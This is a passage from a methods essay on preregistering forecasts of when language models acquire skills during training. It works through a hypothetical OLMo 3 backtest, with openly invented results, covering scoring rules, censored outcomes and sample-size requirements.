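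Preregistration is most convincing when the data don't exist yet. The later checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo have been public for some time, and researchers have published many of their learning curves, so a plan dated today can't show that its author didn't know how those runs turned out. Even an honest forecaster will tend to choose indicators that move shortly before step 1,000 if they know from the literature that Pythia models learn to copy repeated sequences around then.

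The forecaster can state which papers, curves and checkpoints they have already seen. That helps readers judge the risk of hindsight selection but doesn't remove it. A stronger test requires some part of the outcome to be unknown to the forecaster.

One way to limit hindsight selection is to test the method on a model family that the forecaster has never examined. They could develop the method on Pythia, preregister it and then apply it once to Apertus. Readers would have to trust the forecaster, since nobody can prove that they haven't looked at a public file. The forecaster may also already know the outcome from published benchmark scores.

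A new task protects better against hindsight, because nobody has seen how the old checkpoints perform on it. The forecaster registers the forecast, then runs the test on the later checkpoints. The task has to differ from existing ones, however, because models learn tasks in similar orders. Someone who has seen a model's learning curve for capitalising French translations can guess its curve for capitalising Spanish ones.

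A third party can also withhold the answers from the forecasters. In the competitions that Hofman and colleagues describe, an organiser publishes the training data and scores each team's predictions against outcomes that only the organiser has. For public checkpoints, the organiser would have to withhold the test questions too, because anyone can run the model on them to get the answers. Each team should get only one scored attempt, or a small number that the organiser publishes. Otherwise, teams can adjust their forecasts until the score improves.

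The most convincing test uses a model that is unfinished or unreleased. A developer could publish the early checkpoints of a run, invite forecasts and release the rest later. This would be a real forecast instead of a backtest, but it is slow and produces few results, because each run gives only one emergence time per task. If a method's intervals are meant to contain the true time in 90% of cases, one success is weak evidence that they do, because a method that is right only half the time would have a 50% chance of the same result.

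Researchers who study small models can avoid the wait by doing new training runs, as Howe did. Nobody could know the results of those runs in advance, and ten of them cost far less than training one large model.

### What each kind of held-out data shows

A forecaster who reports testing on held-out data may have held out questions, whole tasks, types of task, training runs or model families, and each choice supports a different claim.

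| Held out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Questions | The method works on new questions from the same benchmark |
| Tasks | It works on a new task that resembles the known ones |
| Task types | It works on a different kind of task |
| Seeds | It works on another run of the same recipe |
| Model families | It works on models with a different recipe |

Liu and colleagues tested the submodel probe on held-out questions. BBH, for example, consists of many kinds of puzzle, and they took 50 test questions from each kind and trained on the rest, so the probe had already seen every kind of puzzle in the test. Removing some kinds from the training data would show whether the probe also works on kinds it has not seen.

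The learning-curve study held out one task at a time, so near-copies of that task stayed in the data. Probably 16 of its 26 held-out composite tasks involve translation, and holding out all 16 together would test the method on a new type of task.

The choice of representation can undo part of the separation. Liu and colleagues chose each model's layer by three criteria: whether vectors were similar within a task, whether they differed between tasks, and whether a composite task's vector resembled a combination of its components' vectors. None of these criteria uses the learning curves, which is good practice. But they applied the criteria to a set of tasks that included composites, and they don't say whether that set overlapped with the 26 tasks they later held out. If so, the held-out tasks influenced the choice of representation.

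*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of OLMo checkpoints, gives an example of holding out a type. It trains a probe without one entire grammatical construction, then tests the probe on that construction. The study argues that this test is stricter than three standard controls, such as leaving out particular words. It describes those controls but doesn't run them. Different constructions can share vocabulary, so the study still needs its comparison with a baseline that uses only the individual words.

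Holding out seeds shows that a method isn't fitted to one run, but not that it will work with a new learning rate or dataset. Howe's fixed delay of 975 steps worked on new seeds but failed when the learning rate changed.

Model families with different names can still be very similar. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, for example, come from the same developer and learn tasks in almost the same order. The Pythia models have even more in common, so holding out the 12-billion-parameter model only tests whether a forecasting method works at a different size. A better test of whether it works on a new family would hold out a model from a different developer, trained on different data.

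A forecasting method may work on new tasks in a familiar model family and on familiar tasks in a new family, but fail on new tasks in a new family. A developer about to train a new kind of model needs the method to work in that last case, so the test has to hold out tasks and model families at the same time.

### The case against a strict plan

The main objection to preregistration is that it can commit researchers to a bad measure. The rank correlation in Howe's plan couldn't distinguish between the two alarms, and a report limited to the plan would have left out the internal alarm's much longer lead time. Xun may likewise have preregistered the wrong question by assuming a single onset time.

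The objection that preregistration restricts exploration is especially strong here because nobody knows which indicators are worth testing. Someone has to look through finished runs without a hypothesis to find candidates. Researchers discovered induction heads and the phases of RankMe this way, and a rule that allowed only planned analyses would have prevented both discoveries.

Preregistration allows exploration, but it requires researchers to say which results were planned and which came afterwards, and to test the unplanned ones on fresh data before relying on them. Howe's ratio rule began as an unplanned finding and was then tested on new runs. Xun's explanation of the indeterminate verdicts hasn't yet been tested this way.

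Fresh data also simplifies the statistics. Suppose a researcher searches through many useless indicators, picks one, predicts the direction of its correlation, and then tests it on new runs. The chance of a false success is 5%, however many indicators were searched, because the new runs did not influence the choice.

Holding back runs for confirmation leaves the researcher fewer for exploring. If they use five PolyPythias seeds of one size to find an indicator, they have five left to confirm it. Five runs can be ordered in 120 ways. One matches the predicted order exactly, and four more differ from it by swapping two neighbours, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9. A random order would be one of these five about 4% of the time, and including the next-best orders raises this to nearly 7%. Five runs can therefore confirm an indicator at the 5% level only if the observed correlation is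 at least 0.9, and a useful indicator with a true correlation of 0.6 would usually fail.

The researcher could instead explore with all ten runs of one size and confirm with the ten runs of another. Confirmation with ten runs requires a correlation of only about 0.56 in the predicted direction. A failure would be ambiguous, however, because the indicator might be useless or might work only at the first size.

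## A complete backtest worked through

The design below uses real public models, but we have invented all the results. The goal is to test whether a probe reading taken 10% of the way through training improves forecasts of when a model will pass 80% accuracy on composite tasks, which chain two simple skills together. The baseline forecast copies each task's emergence time from an older model.

A cutoff at 10% of training would fall at 30 billion tokens for Pythia, which trained on 300 billion, and at 590 billion for OLMo 3 7B, which trained on 5.9 trillion. By 590 billion tokens, OLMo 3 would already have learned most of the tasks we want to forecast. We therefore use only the first 300 billion tokens of any run. The cutoff is at 30 billion tokens, roughly step 7,000 for OLMo 3, and scoring stops at 300 billion.

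We measure emergence times as the base-2 logarithm of billions of tokens, so 5 means 32 billion and each extra unit is a doubling. The cutoff is at 4.9 and the window ends at 8.2. An error of 0.5 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.4, whether the task emerged early or late. If we measured errors in plain tokens, the latest tasks would dominate the average.

### The protocol

We develop the indicator on Pythia and seal both OLMo 3 7B and a set of new tasks. An organiser outside the team writes and keeps the tasks. The baseline uses emergence times from OLMo 2 7B. It is hard to beat because the two OLMo generations learn tasks in almost the same order, and it is fair because OLMo 2 existed before OLMo 3.

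1. Hash every weight file, compare the hashes within and between models, and discard checkpoints with duplicated weights.
2. List the permitted inputs. For OLMo 3, these are the checkpoints up to 30 billion tokens and the published training plan. For Pythia and OLMo 2, everything is allowed. Also list any later OLMo 3 results that the team has already seen.
3. Using Pythia alone, choose one indicator, one layer, and one rule with its threshold for turning the reading into a forecast.
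4. Deposit the code, the baseline, the scoring rule and the conditions for success and failure in a public registry.
5. Obtain the new tasks from the organiser, run them on the permitted checkpoints, and deposit a point forecast and an 80% interval for each task.
6. Open the later OLMo 3 checkpoints and score the forecasts once.
7. Report every task, including those that never emerged and those the team had to exclude.

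Suppose that step 3 produces the following indicator. For each composite task, a linear probe at the middle layer tries to read the result of the task's first step. If the task turns "Monday" into "TUESDAY", the probe looks for "Tuesday". The reading, z, is the probe's accuracy minus that of a similar probe on a copy of the model with random weights. A line fitted to the Pythia runs gives the forecast:

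forecast = 9 − 5z

A reading of 0.40 gives a time of 7.0, or 128 billion tokens. A reading below 0.16 gives a time after 8.2, so the task should not emerge within the window.

We build 80% split-conformal intervals, as Howe did, from the errors on 14 Pythia tasks left out of the line fit. The half-width is the 12th smallest error, which we suppose is 0.55 for the indicator and 0.75 for the baseline. We use the sealed test to check these intervals as well as the point forecasts, because OLMo 3 is a new model family.

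We count a task as emerging at the first of three consecutive checkpoints that score above 80%, one of the definitions Liu and colleagues tried in their study of learning curves. We test at least 200 questions per task, so that lucky answers are unlikely to count as emergence. We also use every saved checkpoint in the window, because with checkpoints as far apart as in that study, we couldn't distinguish a task that emerges at 64 billion tokens from one that emerges at 91 billion.

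### The loop over cutoffs

The program makes forecasts at three cutoffs, of which 30 billion tokens is the primary one.

```
# We fixed everything called "frozen" before receiving the tasks.

for run in sealed_runs:
    for cutoff in [15, 30, 60]:            # billions of tokens
        past = checkpoints(run, up_to=cutoff)
        verify_hashes(past)
        for task in sealed_tasks:
            if already_emerged(task, past):
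                continue
            z = frozen_indicator(task, past)
            save(run, cutoff, task,
                 frozen_rule[cutoff](z),       # median, 80% interval
                 frozen_baseline(task, past))  # median, 80% interval

deposit(saved_forecasts)

for f in saved_forecasts:                  # this part runs once
    actual = emergence_time(f.run, f.task, up_to=300)
    record(score(cap(f, 300), cap(actual, 300)))

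report(all_records)
```

The pass at 60 billion tokens reads checkpoints that count as future data for the pass at 30 billion, so the team must let the whole first loop finish without looking at its output or changing the code.

The extra cutoffs show how forecasts improve as the event approaches, but they don't enlarge the sample, because all the forecasts for a task concern the same emergence time. Treating them as separate evidence would also weaken the usual significance test, which loses power as successive differences between two forecasters' errors become more dependent (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024, *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*). The final result therefore uses only the forecasts made at the 30-billion-token cutoff.

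### Four tasks that emerge

Four of the new tasks emerge within the window, at these invented times:

| Task | Actual | Indicator | Error | Baseline | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: next day, in capitals | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| B: colour of an object, first letter | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| C: continent of a country, last letter | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| D: sum of two digits, in words | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
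| Mean | | | 0.45 | | 0.50 |

The skill score is 1 − 0.45/0.50 = 0.10, and the indicator wins on three tasks out of four.

*Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) describes three ways to test such a difference, including the sign test, which counts wins. If the two methods were equally good, each would win a task with probability one half, and the indicator would win at least three of four with probability (4 + 1)/16, or 0.31. Even four wins out of four would have had a probability of 0.06, so the test could not have reached the 5% level with only four tasks.

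The signed-rank test also uses the size of each difference. It gives 0.31 here too, because all four differences have the same size, 0.1.

The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference by its standard error. The differences are 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05. The ratio is 1.0, and for a sample this small the one-sided p-value is about 0.20. None of the three tests gives a reason to prefer the indicator.

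An indicator can also improve a forecast without beating the baseline on its own. Averaging the two forecasts for each task gives errors of 0.35, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.275 and a skill score of 0.45 against the baseline. Most of the gain comes from tasks B and C, where the two methods were wrong in opposite directions. Diebold and Lopez report that simple averages often do very well. But the team would have to register the averaged forecast in advance, and its four wins out of four would still happen by chance with probability 0.06.

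### Scoring the intervals

The interval score rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

where the distance is zero if the interval contains y. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so missing by 0.1 costs as much as making the interval wider by 1.0.

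We know at the cutoff that none of these tasks has emerged, so we raise any lower end below 4.9 to 4.9.

| Task | Actual | Indicator's interval | Score | Baseline's interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.90 to 5.85 | 0.95 | 4.90 to 6.15 | 1.25 |
| B | 6.0 | 5.05 to 6.15 | 1.10 | 5.75 to 7.25 | 1.50 |
| C | 6.5 | 6.45 to 7.55 | 1.10 | 5.35 to 6.85 | 1.50 |
| D | 8.0 | 6.85 to 7.95 | 1.60 | 6.55 to 8.05 | 1.50 |
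| Mean | | | 1.19 | | 1.44 |

The indicator misses task D by 0.05, which adds 0.5 to its score, but its narrower intervals still give it a skill score of 0.17. The scoring rule penalizes forecasters who claim too much precision. If we halved the indicator's half-width to 0.275, it would miss all four tasks and its mean score would rise to 2.3.

### A task that never emerges

Task E asks for the next month spelled backwards, so "May" becomes "enuJ". OLMo 3 doesn't reach 80% on it by 300 billion tokens. Statisticians call this outcome right-censored, because we know only that if the model ever reaches 80%, it does so after the last observation.

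Dropping the task because it has no emergence time to compare with the forecast would favor forecasts that are too early. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) demonstrate this in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They simulated 10,000 products that fail at random times, and scored forecasters after four months on only the 21% that had failed. A forecaster who consistently predicted failure too early got a better score (0.237) than one with the same information and the correct probabilities (0.315). This happened because early forecasts are most wrong for the products that survive, and those were left out of the score.

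They solve this by capping both the forecast and the outcome at the end of the window. Suppose the probe reading for task E is 0.22, which gives a forecast of 7.9. OLMo 2 did not learn the task within its own window, so the baseline's forecast is "not by 300 billion", which we record as 8.2. The capped outcome is also 8.2, so the indicator's error is 0.3 and the baseline's is zero.

Over five tasks, the indicator's mean error is 0.42 and the baseline's is 0.40, so the skill score falls from 0.10 to −0.05. The indicator still beats the baseline on three of the five, but its loss on task E alone is as large as its three wins combined. The sign test doesn't reflect this because it ignores the size of each difference.

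The interval scores favor the indicator instead. Capped at 8.2, the indicator's interval for task E is 0.85 wide and the baseline's is 0.75 wide, and both contain the outcome. The mean interval score is 1.12 for the indicator and 1.30 for the baseline, which gives the indicator a skill score of 0.14. Bracher and colleagues describe a weighted interval score that combines the error of the median with the interval scores. With their standard weights, the skill score is 0.02. Since three reasonable measures give different skill scores, the plan has to specify one as primary. We use the capped error of the point forecast, which gives −0.05.

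Capping works only if the point forecast is a median, because a mean depends on what happens after the window. Suppose two forecasters each give a task a 90% chance of emerging at 64 billion tokens. The first puts the remaining 10% at 400 billion, and the second puts it at 1,600 billion. Both medians are 64 billion, but the means are about 98 and 218 billion. Nothing observed before the window ends at 300 billion tokens could show which mean was better. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring method solves this problem for means.

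Task E also counts as a false alarm, because the indicator predicted emergence within the window. One such task is too few to give a useful false-alarm rate. Howe capped the false-alarm rate at 5% when choosing alarms and required at least five cases without the event on each side of every split between training and test data. Five is a bare minimum, since the true rate could still be as high as 45% even with no false alarms in five cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 independent cases without a false alarm.

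Howe also separates runs that would acquire the ability with more training from runs that never could. We can make the same distinction for task E with OLMo 3's later checkpoints. If the model passes 80% at 400 billion tokens, the forecast was too early, but the probe had still detected something real. The team can report this as a secondary result, but it doesn't change the primary score because the plan fixed the window in advance.

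### An event between two checkpoints

Task F doubles the number of legs an animal has, so "spider" becomes "16". Suppose damaged files leave no usable checkpoint between 64 and 128 billion tokens, and accuracy is 55% at 64 billion and over 80% from 128 billion onwards. The task then emerged between 6.0 and 7.0, measured in log2 of billions of tokens. The indicator's forecast was 6.8 and the baseline's was 6.3, so the indicator was closer only if the task emerged after 6.55, and we can't find out whether it did.

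The general principle in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) is to make a forecast incomplete in the same way as the outcome before scoring it. Capping at the end of the window is one example. Here, we record the outcome as 7.0, the first checkpoint at which the model could do the task, and round both forecasts up to the next usable checkpoint. Both become 7.0, so they tie. Rounding is safe for medians and interval ends because it never reverses the order of two times.

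If the forecasts give full probability distributions, we can break the tie. *Countdown Regression* (2018) describes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster assigned to the interval. If the indicator gave the period from 64 to 128 billion tokens a probability of 0.65 and the baseline gave it 0.58, the indicator's penalty is 0.43 and the baseline's is 0.54.

This logarithmic score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. *Countdown Regression* says that another measure, the Survival-CRPS, is proper too, but Jonkers and colleagues cite later work showing that it need not be. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, the Survival-CRPS gave a better score to the forecaster who predicted failures too early.

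### How many tasks or runs a verdict needs

The number of tasks we need depends on how much better the indicator really is. The table gives the smallest number of independent tasks for which a one-sided sign test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| True chance of winning each task | Tasks needed | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 7 |
| 75% | 23 | 16 |
| 60% | 158 | 90 |

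A test on the average difference gives similar numbers. If the true average and spread were 0.05 and 0.1, as in tasks A to D, we would need about 27 tasks. But four tasks give a poor estimate of the spread, and task E had a difference of −0.3. With a spread of 0.3 and the same average, we would need about 225 tasks.

These numbers assume that each task provides separate evidence, which is doubtful for tasks tested on one model. If OLMo 3 happens to learn everything faster than OLMo 2 did, the baseline will be too late on most tasks at once. Let r be the typical correlation between the differences on two tasks. Then n tasks are worth about

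n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.2, 26 tasks are worth 4.3, and no number of tasks on that model could be worth more than 5. Writing more tasks soon stops helping, and the team has to test more runs.

Bracher and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of several related series, which is what we have. Taggart and colleagues had the same problem with flood forecasts for eight places on one river system, so they averaged the scores over all eight at each forecast time and tested the averages. We can likewise average the differences over all the tasks in a run and treat each run as one observation. If 27 independent tasks would be enough and each run counts as 4.3 of them, we need about seven runs. This estimate is optimistic, because a task that favours the indicator on one model may favour it on others.

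Seven suitable runs are hard to find. The models in the learning-curve study come from only four families, and the ten PolyPythias runs at 410 million weights all share one recipe. The smaller PolyPythias models are unlikely to help, because Liu and colleagues excluded Pythia models below 410 million weights for poor performance.

A team may want to add runs one at a time and stop when the result is clear, but repeating an ordinary test after each run raises the chance of a false success. Some running lower bounds remain valid however often the team checks them, though they require more data. In simulations comparing interval forecasts, *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) found that such a bound needed 1.9 to 3.3 times as many forecasts as the Diebold–Mariano test to reach the same power.

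### Success, failure or no verdict

Before opening the sealed data, the team also has to decide how much improvement would be worth having. Suppose the baseline's average error on Pythia is 0.5, and the team decides that a probe is worth the trouble only if it reduces this by at least 0.10. The plan then defines three outcomes, using a 90% confidence interval for the average improvement:

- The indicator succeeds if the average improvement is at least 0.10 and the whole interval is above zero.
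- It fails if the whole interval is below 0.10.
- Any other result is no verdict.

A real but tiny improvement counts as a failure under these rules, but a wide interval around zero does not, because the true improvement could still be large enough to be useful.

For tasks A to F, the improvements are 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3 and 0. The average is −0.02 and the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.12, so the result is "no verdict". The calculation treats the six tasks as independent, and accounting for their correlation would widen the interval.

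Even with more data, a success would support only the forecasting rule that the team froze. A different probe, or the same probe at another layer, might do better or worse. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not the models that produce them.

If the OLMo 3 run ends with no verdict, the team can apply the same frozen rule to another sealed model, such as Apertus, and combine the results. If they change the rule after seeing how it did on OLMo 3, OLMo 3 becomes development data and the count of sealed runs restarts from zero.
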